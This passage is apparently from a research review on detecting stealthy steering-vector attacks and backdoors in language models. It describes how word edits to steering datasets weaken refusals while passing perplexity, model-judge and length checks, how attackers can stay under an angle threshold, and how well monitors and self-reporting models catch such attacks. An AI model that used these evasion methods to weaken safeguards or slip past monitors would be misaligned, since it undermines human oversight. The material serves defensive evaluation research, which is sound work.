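which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an observer who is always right. A backdoor is undetectable to a group of observers if none of them can achieve an advantage much above zero.

Whether an attack counts as stealthy depends on how much of the model the observer can see and how much computing power they have. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a white-box observer has a complete description of the model, while a black-box observer can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box undetectability is the stricter standard because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, an observer with the whole model can also run every black-box test. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that no efficient algorithm can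 detect from statistically undetectable ones, which even an observer with unlimited computing time could not detect.

These definitions come from work on backdoors in a model's weights. Studies of steering attacks usually rely on a few tests instead, and an attack that passes them may still fail another.

### What each test can reveal

| What the observer inspects | Typical tests | What they can reveal | What they miss |
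|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Perplexity, human reading, a model acting as judge | Garbled or openly harmful wording | Changes outside that text |
| The steering vector | Length, angle to known directions | An unusually long vector, or one that points against the refusal direction | Harm that works through other directions |
| Ordinary behaviour | Benchmark scores, the advertised effect | General damage, or a vector that doesn't do its job | Changes that appear only on harmful requests or after a trigger |
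| Hidden states | Distance from normal activity, a trained classifier | A large or familiar push | A weak or unfamiliar push, or one added after the inspected layer |
| Files and code | Hashes, signatures, code scans, recomputing the vector | Differences from a trusted original, suspicious code | Harm already present in the original or in the texts behind a vector |

If an attack doesn't change the prompt, the prompt's perplexity doesn't change either, so an experiment showing that the prompt passes a perplexity filter adds no evidence of stealth. Perplexity is informative only for text that the attack changes, such as the model's reply or the texts used to compute a steering vector.

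Human readers can notice odd meanings that perplexity doesn't capture, but their judgments depend heavily on whether they can see the original text. Someone may accept an altered sentence on its own but question it when it appears beside the original.

A model acting as judge can read far more text than a person can, but its verdicts mean little without controls. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find harmful or tampered texts in their steering datasets. As a control, they gave it 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and it flagged all the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. This shows that the judge can detect openly harmful requests. But the poisoned datasets contained mostly harmless-looking texts with a few words changed, and the judge flagged only about 2 per cent of those. Examples of known tampering would have made a better control. Judges also do worse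 when they aren't told what to look for. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether model judges could find hidden intentions in replies, and many missed a large share of cases when they weren't given the type of intention.

An observer should measure the length of αv, not of v alone. If a vector points towards or away from refusal, the observer should compare its angle with those of benign vectors made from similar texts. Random directions are a poor baseline because they are nearly at right angles to any given vector, so a cosine similarity of 0.1 would be extraordinary among them. Similarities between vectors computed from real texts can be much larger. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) started from a steering vector for Qwen3-14B, randomly swapped the two labels within each pair of texts and recomputed the vector. The new vectors' similarities with the original had a standard deviation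 of 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions, and a quarter of them were above 0.5.

Tests of ordinary behaviour can miss a malicious vector. The brand-promoting plugin, for instance, did its advertised job well. File and code checks require access to the machine or its files, which a customer who only exchanges text with the model doesn't have.

### A push compared with normal variation

To judge whether a hidden state is unusual, an observer needs to know how much hidden states normally vary. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, treat this as a statistical test. They assume that for prompts similar to a given one, the hidden states at a chosen layer follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Steering moves the mean by αv and leaves the spread unchanged. If the observer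 knows v, the most powerful test calculates the score

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h' − μ)

and raises an alarm when s is above a threshold. How well the test can work depends on the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

which is the number of standard deviations by which steering shifts the score.

One added vector can be far easier to detect than another of the same length. Suppose, as an invented example, that each hidden state consists of two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Adding 3 to the first number gives an SNR of 0.3, and adding 3 to the second gives an SNR of 3. If the observer accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of clean hidden states, the best test detects the first change 9 per cent of the time and the second 91 per cent of the time.

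Real hidden states don't exactly follow a normal distribution, and an observer rarely knows v in advance. A classifier trained on examples of steering can recognise similar vectors, but it may miss unfamiliar ones, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa's detectors did.

### Detections and false alarms

Two rates describe a test with a fixed threshold:

true positive rate (TPR) = attacked cases that raise an alarm / all attacked cases

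false positive rate (FPR) = clean cases that raise an alarm / all clean cases

Neither rate is enough alone, since a test that always raises an alarm has a true positive rate (TPR) of 100 per cent but also a false positive rate (FPR) of 100 per cent. In the guessing game, an observer who follows the test is right with probability ½ TPR + ½ (1 − FPR), so their advantage is TPR − FPR, which is zero for the test that always raises an alarm.

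Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUC. It equals the chance that a random attacked case scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(s_attacked > s_clean) + ½ P(s_attacked = s_clean)

Suppose two attacked cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacked case has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one attacked and one clean case, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance. An AUC far below 0.5 isn't evidence of stealth, because an observer could reverse the test and raise an alarm for low scores.

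A high AUC can also hide poor performance at the threshold an operator would choose. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's statistical model, an SNR of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92. But if the operator allows false alarms on only 1 per cent of clean cases, the test detects 37 per cent of attacks.

### When attacks are rare

A detector that raises no false alarms in 100 clean trials could still have a false positive rate of about 3 per cent. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 independent trials would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 3 per cent.

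The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If a share π of sessions is attacked, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose that one session in 1,000 is attacked. Among 100,000 sessions, 100 are attacked and the detector catches 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 3 per cent, it raises about 3,000 false alarms among the 99,900 clean sessions, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms are real. To show with the same confidence that at least half of the alarms were real, the researchers would need about 3,150 independent clean trials without a false alarm.

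Fonseca Rivera and Africa report no false positives on clean inputs, and their settings list 125 clean trials. If those trials were independent, the true rate of false positives could still be as high as 2.4 per cent. In another of their experiments, on Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 4 to 6 per cent.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, show how much this matters for a related problem. They tested detectors that read records of an AI agent's tool use and look for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. One had a seemingly good AUC of 0.879. At the chosen threshold, it caught 77 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 19 per cent of clean sessions. If attackers had hijacked 2 per cent of sessions, only 7.6 per cent of its alarms would be real.

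Precision also depended on the kind of clean session. It would be 11.7 per cent with only ordinary clean sessions and 3.9 per cent with only difficult ones, which are harmless but easily mistaken for attacks. A model steered for a legitimate purpose is a similarly difficult case, so a test whose only clean cases are unsteered models will probably make a detector of malicious vectors look better than it is.

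Another detector from Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms on 825 clean sessions, so its measured precision was perfect. They add that its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent, which would reduce precision to 77 per cent.

Even a defence with a very low false positive rate may intervene mostly in harmless cases if attacks are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that wrongly intervenes in one harmless case in 1,000. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, only 47.4 per cent of its interventions are justified. The paper recommends reporting this share, called precision, for a range of attack rates, because operators rarely know the real one. It also recommends limiting checks to important decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. For steering attacks, checking vectors when somebody downloads them might therefore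 work better than checking every reply.

A detector can also have high precision just by raising very few alarms. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour, therefore reports precision with the false negative rate, the share of bad cases the monitor misses.

### How rarely ordinary prompts activate a hidden change

A backdoor that acts on a single prompt could pass very many behavioural tests. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) calculated how likely ordinary prompts are to trigger one. They edit the weights of one layer so that part of it responds to a trigger prompt by adding a vector to the hidden state, which makes the model give a chosen reply. This resembles steering that switches on for one prompt. They present the method mainly as a way to correct a model's mistakes, but warn that an attacker could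 also use it.

Let φ(p) be the vector that represents prompt p at this layer, scaled to length one, and let τ be the same vector for the trigger. In the simplest case, the altered part responds when

φ(p)·τ > 1 − θ

where θ is a small number. If θ were 0.01, for instance, a prompt's vector would need a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the trigger's.

The chance of this happening by accident depends on how widely the vectors of ordinary prompts are spread. Sutton and colleagues measure the spread by an "intrinsic dimension",

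n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P( (x − y)·y ≥ δ )

where x and y are the vectors of two prompts drawn independently from a distribution D. For vectors of length one, (x − y)·y is their cosine similarity minus one. When δ is slightly below zero, the formula therefore asks how often two random prompts point in nearly the same direction. The less often they do, the larger n is.

Their theorem states that for a fixed trigger, if test prompts come at random from D,

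P(a test prompt activates the change) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2), where n = n(D, 2θ(θ − 2))

The chance of accidental activation falls exponentially as the intrinsic dimension grows. The simplest case can be proved with two independent random prompts. If each activates the change with probability P, both do with probability P². Both vectors are then close to τ, and so must be close to each other. By the definition of n, two random vectors are that close with probability 2^−(1 + n), so P² can't be larger than this. Taking the square root gives the theorem.

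If n is 19, for example, the bound is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1,000 per prompt. An evaluator who sends 500 independent ordinary prompts has at most a 39 per cent chance of activating the change at least once. If n is 39, the bound is about one in a million per prompt.

A second theorem covers an evaluator with a fixed list of prompts and an attacker who picks the trigger at random, for example by adding typing errors to a sentence. The same bound applies to each prompt on the list, but n now measures the spread of the possible triggers. The attacker can choose a distribution of triggers so that the evaluator is unlikely to find the trigger with any particular list.

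Both theorems rest on assumptions that may fail. They assume that prompts are drawn at random from D, which isn't true when an evaluator deliberately searches for triggers. They also assume that the weights implement the response rule exactly, but Sutton and colleagues could only approximate it in the Llama and Mamba models. The bound is weak when n is small, as it is for a chatbot that receives nearly the same question all day, and n has to be estimated from a sample of prompts.

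In experiments on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, almost no other prompts activated changes in the middle and later layers. Changes in early layers were less selective, as expected from the lower intrinsic dimension there. Sutton and colleagues call accidental activations "false positives", which here does not mean false alarms by a defender. Each accidental activation gives an evaluator a chance to discover the attack.

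The theorems also say nothing about other traces of the change. To make room for it, Sutton and colleagues overwrite an existing part of the layer, which can slightly affect replies to other prompts. They measured this by having both models score text from the original model:

perplexity ratio = edited model's perplexity / original model's perplexity

A ratio of 1 means no change. In later layers, most of the excess came from overwriting the old part rather than from the new behaviour. The researchers describe such attacks as undetectable, but comparing the file's hash with the original's reveals the change. These theorems don't cover an ordinary steering vector either, because it acts on every prompt.

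### What makes a test fair

When researchers test a detector, the clean and attacked cases should differ only in the attack. If they send harmful prompts to a steered model and harmless ones to a clean model, a detector can score perfectly just by recognising harmful prompts. Sending the same prompts to both models avoids this. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar problem in a public dataset of agent records. The text "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of its ordinary clean training sessions but in fewer than 5 per cent of the attacked ones. A detector that read the full text had an AUC of 0.999 on this dataset but 0.52, about chance, on another. It had probably learned quirks of the first dataset rather than how a hijacked agent behaves.

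Researchers also have to decide what counts as clean. Fonseca Rivera and Africa counted a model as correct when it ignored random noise added to its hidden states. This makes sense if the aim is to recognise meaningful concepts. But Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusals, so an operator concerned with safety would want to detect them too.

Comparing vectors requires a common measure of strength. Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Luo and colleagues match vectors by their effect on neutral prompts rather than by length. Their measure, κ, is the sum that Li and Kasneci applied to refusal tokens, but taken over all possible next tokens and averaged over the prompts. For a vector v applied at a small strength α, κ is approximately ½ α² vᵀFv, where the matrix F records how sensitive the model's predictions are to pushes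 in each direction. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every vector until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. Fonseca Rivera and Africa matched their random noise to the steering vectors only by length, so the noise may have disturbed the model less and been easier to ignore. An attack can also escape detection at a strength too low to do any harm, so researchers should measure detection and attack success at the same strength.

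Detection should usually be measured on the unit someone would act on, such as a whole reply or a downloaded vector. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of tokens and its errors are independent, 87 per cent of clean 200-token replies will contain at least one false alarm. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) gives another example of a misleading token-based score. Requiring several flagged tokens in a row allowed a lower threshold while keeping false alarms at 5 per cent. The detectors then flagged more tokens before a failure, but the first alarm came no earlier.

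Related cases also shouldn't count as independent evidence. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) evaluates a monitor of an agent's hidden states by keeping all steps from an episode together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, the monitor could do well by recognising episodes from training. The same applies to false positive rates. If 125 clean trials were 25 independent ones repeated five times, finding no false alarms would rule out only rates above 11 per cent.

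Thresholds should be fixed before the test, and operators should then check them on their own data. In one experiment, Abbasi and colleagues hid the agent's tool names from a trained detector to simulate a set of entirely new tools. The detector's false positive rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent at the same threshold.

A detector that works against an unsuspecting attacker may fail once the attacker knows about it. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of agent monitors and found that only one included attackers who adapted to the defence. In their own test, just lengthening the planted text reduced the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77 to 3 per cent, though they didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. That check is necessary because evading detection can make an attack less effective. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues required their poisoned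 vectors to pass a check on the angle to the refusal direction, most of the added harm disappeared.

Claims of stealth need to be tested against a defender who knows how the attack works. The guessing game includes such defenders because it considers every efficient algorithm, even one designed for the particular attack. In practice, researchers can give the defender examples of attacked systems, the layer involved or the steering vector itself, while withholding anything the attacker could keep secret, such as a trigger. If this defender fails, that is much stronger evidence of stealth than the failure of a general-purpose filter. The number of trials also matters, since a defender who detects none of 20 independent attacks might still detect up to 14 per cent of such attacks in the long run.

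## How well hidden is a poisoned steering dataset?

Users who compute a steering vector from its example texts are still vulnerable if somebody has altered the texts. In June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues published an attack that changes a few words in them. The resulting vector, added to a model's hidden states, kept its advertised effect but also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. They ran several tests on the same vectors and compared each one with a clean vector made for the same purpose, so the results show which observers would notice the attack.

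### The edited texts

The vectors had four advertised purposes: making a model reply in Spanish, in French, in lower case or in bold text. The researchers made each kind for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which gave eight combinations. Each dataset contained 20 pairs of texts. Each pair had an ordinary request followed by an instruction, such as to reply in lower case, and the same request without the instruction. The researchers ran the attack three times for each combination, producing 24 poisoned datasets. They never edited the instructions.

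The attack changed about 120 tokens in each dataset, or 4 to 6 per cent. Most changes swapped a word for a near-synonym, such as "short" for "concise" or "poem" for "poetry". A minority altered the meaning, such as "Japan" to "China" or "recipe" to "receipt". Each text had three changes on average, which could be easy to notice in a short one. For example, three changes would alter more than a third of the eight words in "Describe how a refrigerator works to a 10-year-old".

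Aidakhmetov and colleagues consider the edited texts plausible paraphrases, but they didn't test this on human readers. They capped each text's perplexity at 2,000, although they associate scores above 1,000 with the gibberish produced by older attacks. They don't report perplexity for the final texts, only for the steered models' replies to harmless requests. Those replies were about as fluent with the poisoned vectors as with the clean ones.

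The study also leaves out a simple check, which is to compare the two texts in each pair word by word. In a clean dataset of this kind, the texts are identical apart from the instruction. The attack has to break this match, because the same edit in both texts would largely cancel out in the subtraction. A user could also delete the instruction from one text and use the result in place of the other. This would probably undo much of the poisoning, but perhaps not all of it, since an edited word may affect the hidden state differently when an instruction follows. An attacker could get around the check by sharing a dataset whose pairs were never supposed to match.

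### How small changes add up

A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so each edited text contributes a small part of the total change. With 20 pairs,

poisoned v − clean v = (1/20) Σ Δ⁺ − (1/20) Σ Δ⁻

where Δ⁺ is the change in the hidden state of a text with the instruction and Δ⁻ the change for a text without it.

Suppose the edits move every text's hidden state by the same distance δ. If the directions are random, the moves mostly cancel and the vector shifts by only about 0.3δ. But if every text with the instruction moves away from refusal and every text without it moves towards refusal, the vector shifts by 2δ, all of it against refusal. Real edits are less coordinated, but the example shows why a larger dataset offers no protection by itself. If the attacker edits every pair in a dataset of 2,000, the vector still shifts by 2δ.

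### What the poisoned vectors did

To measure the effect, Aidakhmetov and colleagues sent each steered model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, using the clean and poisoned vectors at the same strength. Three other models judged the replies to harmful requests, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two judges rated it harmful. The judges had instructions to treat incoherent or irrelevant replies as safe.

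Averaged over the three runs, the attack success rate with the poisoned vectors ranged from 20 to 55 per cent across the eight combinations. With the clean vectors, it was below 11 per cent for seven of the eight. The exception was the lower-case vector for Gemma, which had a success rate of 25 per cent when clean and 49 per cent when poisoned.

The table shows four of the combinations. The anti-refusal direction is the refusal direction reversed, so a vector pointing along it makes refusals less likely.

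| Model and purpose | Rise in cosine with the anti-refusal direction | Rise in attack success rate | Change in advertised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, lower case | 0.47 | 51 points | +8 points |
| Llama, bold text | 0.49 | 44 points | Within 7 points |
| Gemma, bold text | 0.37 | 25 points | +1 point |
| Llama, Spanish | 0.35 | 19 points | −1 point |

The researchers measured the advertised effect as the share of replies to harmless requests that had the promised language or format. Poisoning never reduced this share by more than 7 percentage points in any of the eight combinations, and it raised the share by 11 points for Gemma's Spanish vector. A user who checked only the advertised effect would have no reason to reject most of these vectors. These results contradict Yan and colleagues, who write that earlier attacks of this kind produce vectors without a normal function.

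Gemma's lower-case vector would fail the same check even without poisoning. The clean version produced lower-case replies only 14 per cent of the time, so a careful user would discard either version.

The researchers set the attacker's recommended strength at the level that gave the most harmful answers while the vector still seemed to work normally. A user who picked a lower strength would probably see less harm. In the main tests, the researchers added the vector only while the model read the prompt, but the attack also worked in the two combinations of model and vector where they added it throughout the reply at lower strengths. The success rate was 43 per cent for Gemma's Spanish vector, compared with 2 per cent for the clean version, and 40 per cent for Llama's lower-case vector, compared with 6 per cent for the clean version.

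All three judges agreed on 96 per cent of 17,888 replies, so a single unusual judge is unlikely to have produced the result. However, judges can share the same mistakes, and the study includes no human labels. To explain a difference of 40 or 50 points, shared mistakes would have to be much more common with poisoned vectors than with clean ones.

### Why the vector's length reveals so little

For seven of the eight combinations, the poisoned vector was between 0.96 and 1.20 times as long as the clean one. Llama's bold-text vector was 1.78 times as long, but only because the clean version was unusually short. A user with only the poisoned version would find its length normal for Llama. However, at the same steering strength, the poisoned vector pushed the model 1.78 times as hard as the clean one, which may account for part of the 44-point rise in success rate.

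The geometry explains how a vector can change its effect without changing its length. The poisoned lower-case vector for Llama had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with the anti-refusal direction. If the vector is scaled to length one, 0.48 of it lies along that direction. By Pythagoras, the part at right angles has length

√(1 − 0.48²) ≈ 0.88

The clean vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.007, so nearly all of its length was at right angles to the anti-refusal direction.

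| Lower-case vector for Llama, scaled to length one | Part along the anti-refusal direction | Part at right angles | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.007 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Poisoned | 0.48 | 0.88 | 1 |

The poisoned vector thus pushes strongly against refusal but loses only 12 per cent of its length in all other directions. The edits could also have changed what the remaining 88 per cent does, but the part that produces lower-case replies evidently survived, since those replies rose from 83 to 91 per cent.

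An observer who measured the angle between each vector and the anti-refusal direction would see a clear difference between clean and poisoned vectors. The clean vectors' cosine similarities with that direction were all between −0.10 and 0.10, while the poisoned vectors' averaged between 0.22 and 0.59, depending on the combination. However, all eight clean vectors concerned language or formatting. Li and colleagues found that unpoisoned vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness also point against refusal, so a threshold based on the eight clean vectors could raise false alarms for vectors with other purposes.

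### Seventeen flags among 960 texts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the texts and flagged 17 of the 960 poisoned ones (1.8 per cent) and none of the 320 clean ones. Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that the audit detects a small side effect of the edits rather than the attack itself.

The flagged texts support this interpretation. Eleven of them came from the request about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, with "refrigerator" replaced by another noun, such as "bartender". Pairing that noun with a child apparently raised child-safety concerns. Three more came from a sentence about eating a dead cow, with the word for the food replaced by a word for a human. The judge was reacting to accidentally disturbing sentences, and an edit can weaken refusals without producing a disturbing sentence.

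Users accept or reject a dataset as a whole. If each text in a poisoned dataset of 40 had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of being flagged, a user who rejected any dataset with a flagged text would catch about 52 per cent of the poisoned ones, since 1 − (1 − 0.018)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.52.

Most of the flags came from one request, so they were not independent. The study doesn't give the number of datasets with a flag, but its other figures give a range. If each dataset contains the refrigerator request twice, once with the instruction and once without, its 11 flags must come from at least six datasets. The other six flags may belong to the same datasets or to different ones, so between 6 and 17 of the 24 poisoned datasets (25 to 71 per cent) had at least one flag.

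That is a much higher detection rate than you would expect from the 1.8 per cent figure, but the audit is still not a good defence. It raised no false alarms on the eight clean datasets, but with so few, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 31 per cent. A user who read a flagged sentence about a bartender might also blame careless writing rather than an attack. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also point out that an attacker can run the same audit before publishing and replace any text that fails.

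### Editing words compared with replacing examples

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied a cruder form of corruption, replacing or mislabelling whole pairs of examples. They tested six behaviours on three models with three to seven billion weights, usually with training sets of 800 pairs. The intended behaviour changed little until 10 to 20 per cent of the pairs were corrupted.

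The type of corruption made a large difference. Replacing examples with random characters shortened the vector but hardly changed its direction. Swapping the labels of some pairs had a similar but stronger effect, because a swapped pair contributes −v instead of v. If a share p of the pairs is swapped, the average becomes

(1 − p)v + p(−v) = (1 − 2p)v

Swapping 20 per cent of the labels shortened the vector to about 60 per cent of its length, which a user can offset by raising the steering strength. Examples of a different behaviour did more damage, because they turned the vector towards that behaviour and could make the model show it.

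These percentages are not comparable with the 4 to 6 per cent of tokens changed in the word-editing attack. Aidakhmetov and colleagues allowed at most five changes per text, so 120 changes must be spread over at least 24 of the 40 texts. The attack therefore made small changes to most of the dataset.

A rough calculation shows what an attacker gains by doing this. Suppose that somebody replaces a share p of the pairs with openly harmful and harmless requests, whose difference points against refusal. If this difference is as long as the advertised vector and at right angles to it, the combined vector's cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction is

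p / √((1 − p)² + p²)

Reaching 0.48 would require replacing about 35 per cent of the pairs. Anyone who read the dataset would see the harmful requests, and the Claude audit would probably catch them too, since it flagged every openly harmful request in its control test.

Anderson and colleagues also tested robust averaging, which gives less weight to examples far from the rest. One method, the Lee-Valiant estimator, removed most of the effect of random or mislabelled examples, except when they made up a very large share of the data. It was less reliable when the inserted behaviour resembled the intended one, and in one such case it treated the clean examples as outliers and turned the vector further towards the inserted behaviour. Other robust methods did little better than ordinary averaging.

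Robust averaging would probably be a weak defence against word edits. It relies on a majority of good examples, but the attack can shift most of the texts slightly and leave no obvious outliers. Neither study tested robust averaging against word edits.

### Removing the refusal direction

The large angle between a poisoned vector and its clean counterpart suggests a more direct defence. The user can remove the refusal direction from the vector, as Li and colleagues did with honest vectors, using v' = v − (v·r)r, where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one. Reversing r gives the same result because the two minus signs cancel. For the lower-case vector in the example, the operation removes the 0.48 component and leaves the 0.88 component.

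Aidakhmetov and colleagues applied this correction to all the poisoned vectors. It lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 51 percentage points, with an average of 27. They express its benefit as the share of the gap recovered:

(success with poisoned vector − success after removal) / (success with poisoned vector − success with clean vector)

In the study, the correction recovered an average of 82 per cent of the gap between the clean and poisoned success rates. For example, if poisoning raised the success rate from 5 to 55 per cent, a correction of that size would lower it to 14 per cent. In three of the eight combinations, the success rate fell to the clean level or below, a recovery of at least 100 per cent. If the 82 per cent is a simple average of all eight, the other five recovered at most 71 per cent on average.

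The correction changed the advertised effect by only 9 points at most. Applied to clean vectors, it changed the attack success rate by at most 5 points and the advertised effect by at most 2, excluding Gemma's lower-case vector. A user could therefore apply it to every downloaded formatting vector without first deciding which are suspicious.

When Li and Kasneci removed the refusal direction from honest vectors, they restored much less of the lost safety than the same defence did against this attack. This makes sense because the attack was designed to push along the direction that the defence removes, whereas accidental damage can occur along other directions.

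The test also favoured the defender, because Aidakhmetov and colleagues used the same estimated direction for the attack and the defence. A real defender would have to estimate the direction themselves, perhaps from different prompts. Suppose the defender's estimate has cosine similarity c with the attacker's direction, and the rest of the poisoned vector is at right angles to both. After the correction, a fraction 1 − c² of the push along the attacker's direction remains, which is 19 per cent if c is 0.9 and 51 per cent if c is 0.7.

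An attacker could also aim at a different refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found several that are largely independent of the standard one, although each additional direction was less effective. Nobody has shown that word edits can turn a steering vector towards one of these directions. If they can, removing the standard direction might not help much.

### An attacker who limits the angle

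A defender could reject any vector that is too similar to the anti-refusal direction, instead of correcting it. To test whether an attacker could get past such a check, Aidakhmetov and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama's lower-case dataset with five limits on the vector's cosine similarity to that direction. The table shows two of these limits.

| Vector | Cosine with the anti-refusal direction | Attack success rate |
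|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.007 | 4.3% |
| Poisoned, limit of 0.10 | At most 0.10 | 5.7% |
| Poisoned, limit of 0.30 | 0.21 | 8.3% |
| Poisoned, no limit | 0.48 | 55% |

Under each of the five limits, the attack kept at most 9 per cent of its original gain. The advertised effect stayed strong. Under the limit of 0.10, the model replied in lower case 87 per cent of the time.

This result also partly makes up for the main experiment's lack of a control with untargeted word changes. Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors can weaken refusals, so some of the harm might have come from disturbing the dataset rather than from turning the vector in a particular direction. The limited attacks still edited the texts but caused little harm, which suggests that the direction was responsible. However, they may have made fewer edits than the main attack, so a dataset with as many random synonym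 changes as that attack would be a better control.

The test is weaker evidence that a threshold would stop a determined attacker. The search reached 0.48 without a limit but only 0.21 with a limit of 0.30, so a better search could presumably get closer to 0.30 and do more harm. The safe threshold may also differ between vectors. For one of the eight combinations in the main experiment, the poisoned vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.22, yet poisoning raised the success rate by at least 19 points. On Llama's lower-case vector, poisoning with a cosine similarity of 0.21 raised it by only 4 points. The limited attacker was also still trying to move along the direction that the defender was watching. An attacker who expected the check would have more reason to look for a different direction.

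### Where the attack has yet to be tried

The larger of the two models has eight billion weights, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues caution that hidden states in bigger models may have a different geometry. They tried to produce only one hidden effect, weaker refusals. Another attacker might want to promote a product or spread a false claim. Neither goal has an obvious connection with the refusal direction, so the defences would need to change, and a defender would have to guess the attacker's goal before knowing which direction to measure or remove.

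It is also unclear whether a poisoned dataset works on more than one model. The attacker chooses the edits by examining one model's hidden states, but anyone can download the texts and use them with another model. If the effect carries over, a single dataset could affect users of many models, including ones the attacker never tested. Otherwise, a victim who uses a different model may get a harmless vector.

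## Can the model or a monitor detect an added vector?

A user can check a steering vector, or the texts used to make it, before loading it. Once the vector is changing a model's hidden states, an operator can ask the model whether anything is unusual, or run a separate monitor that reads the hidden states. In this research, a model "detects" a vector if its answers depend on whether researchers added one. The word doesn't imply that the model is conscious of anything.

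### Training models to report a vector

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open chat models to report whether a steering vector was present and which concept it represented. They used 500 concepts, such as "hammer" and "courage". To make each vector, they took the model's hidden state on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted its average hidden state on 152 ordinary words. They added the vector at the last token of a prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and asked a question such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?"

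In half of the training examples about detection, the model had to name the concept. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a wrong concept. The rest contained random noise or no vector, and the model had to answer that it detected nothing.

They then tested the models on 121 new concepts, including words in 13 languages and types of text such as chess notation. The table gives averages over five training runs.

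| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported a vector in the 125 clean trials.

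DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 8B missed at least half of the vectors, and the researchers don't fully understand why. The result also depends on the test, as Llama 3 8B detected 88 per cent at almost the same depth in a separate experiment on where to add the vector. When the researchers trained and tested Gemma with vectors added only a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported one every time, even on clean inputs.

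Gemma's detection rate also rose with the vector's strength, from zero at a strength of 0.5 to 56 per cent at 1 and 94 per cent at 2. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent when the system prompt was about one concept and the vector represented another.

The training damaged other abilities, most severely in Gemma and less in the Qwen models. Gemma's accuracy fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent on MMLU and from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Applying only 90 per cent of the weight changes raised these scores to 58.0 and 33.2 per cent without reducing detection, but an operator would still lose a lot of accuracy in exchange for detection.

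### How an added vector becomes a report

To find out how Gemma produces its reports, Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared its hidden states with and without the vector. At layer ℓ, the difference is

Δ(ℓ) = h_steered(ℓ) − h_clean(ℓ)

At layer 28, just after the vector is added, this difference points in a different direction for each concept. Over the following layers, the differences turn towards a shared "detection direction", defined as the average difference at layer 41. For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between their differences and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 to about 0.75.

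Some of this convergence is unsurprising. The trained model's reports begin in similar ways, so its last layers have to prepare similar words whatever the concept. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers fitted the formula

Δ(41) ≈ Av + b

with one matrix A and one vector b for all concepts. For 28 new concepts, its predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true differences, compared with 0.44 for a formula that only stretched v. They then added the predicted difference directly at layer 41, skipping the layers in between. The probability of a detection report was 0.503, almost exactly the 0.502 that ordinary steering produced. Adding v itself at layer 41 gave only 0.326. The report therefore depends on the layers turning the vector, and it can't come from the original vector alone.

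Detection does not seem to depend on any small part of the model. Switching off the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3 per cent. The untrained model also rotates added vectors consistently, but towards a different direction. The researchers conclude that training redirected an existing process instead of building a new one.

### Vectors outside the training examples

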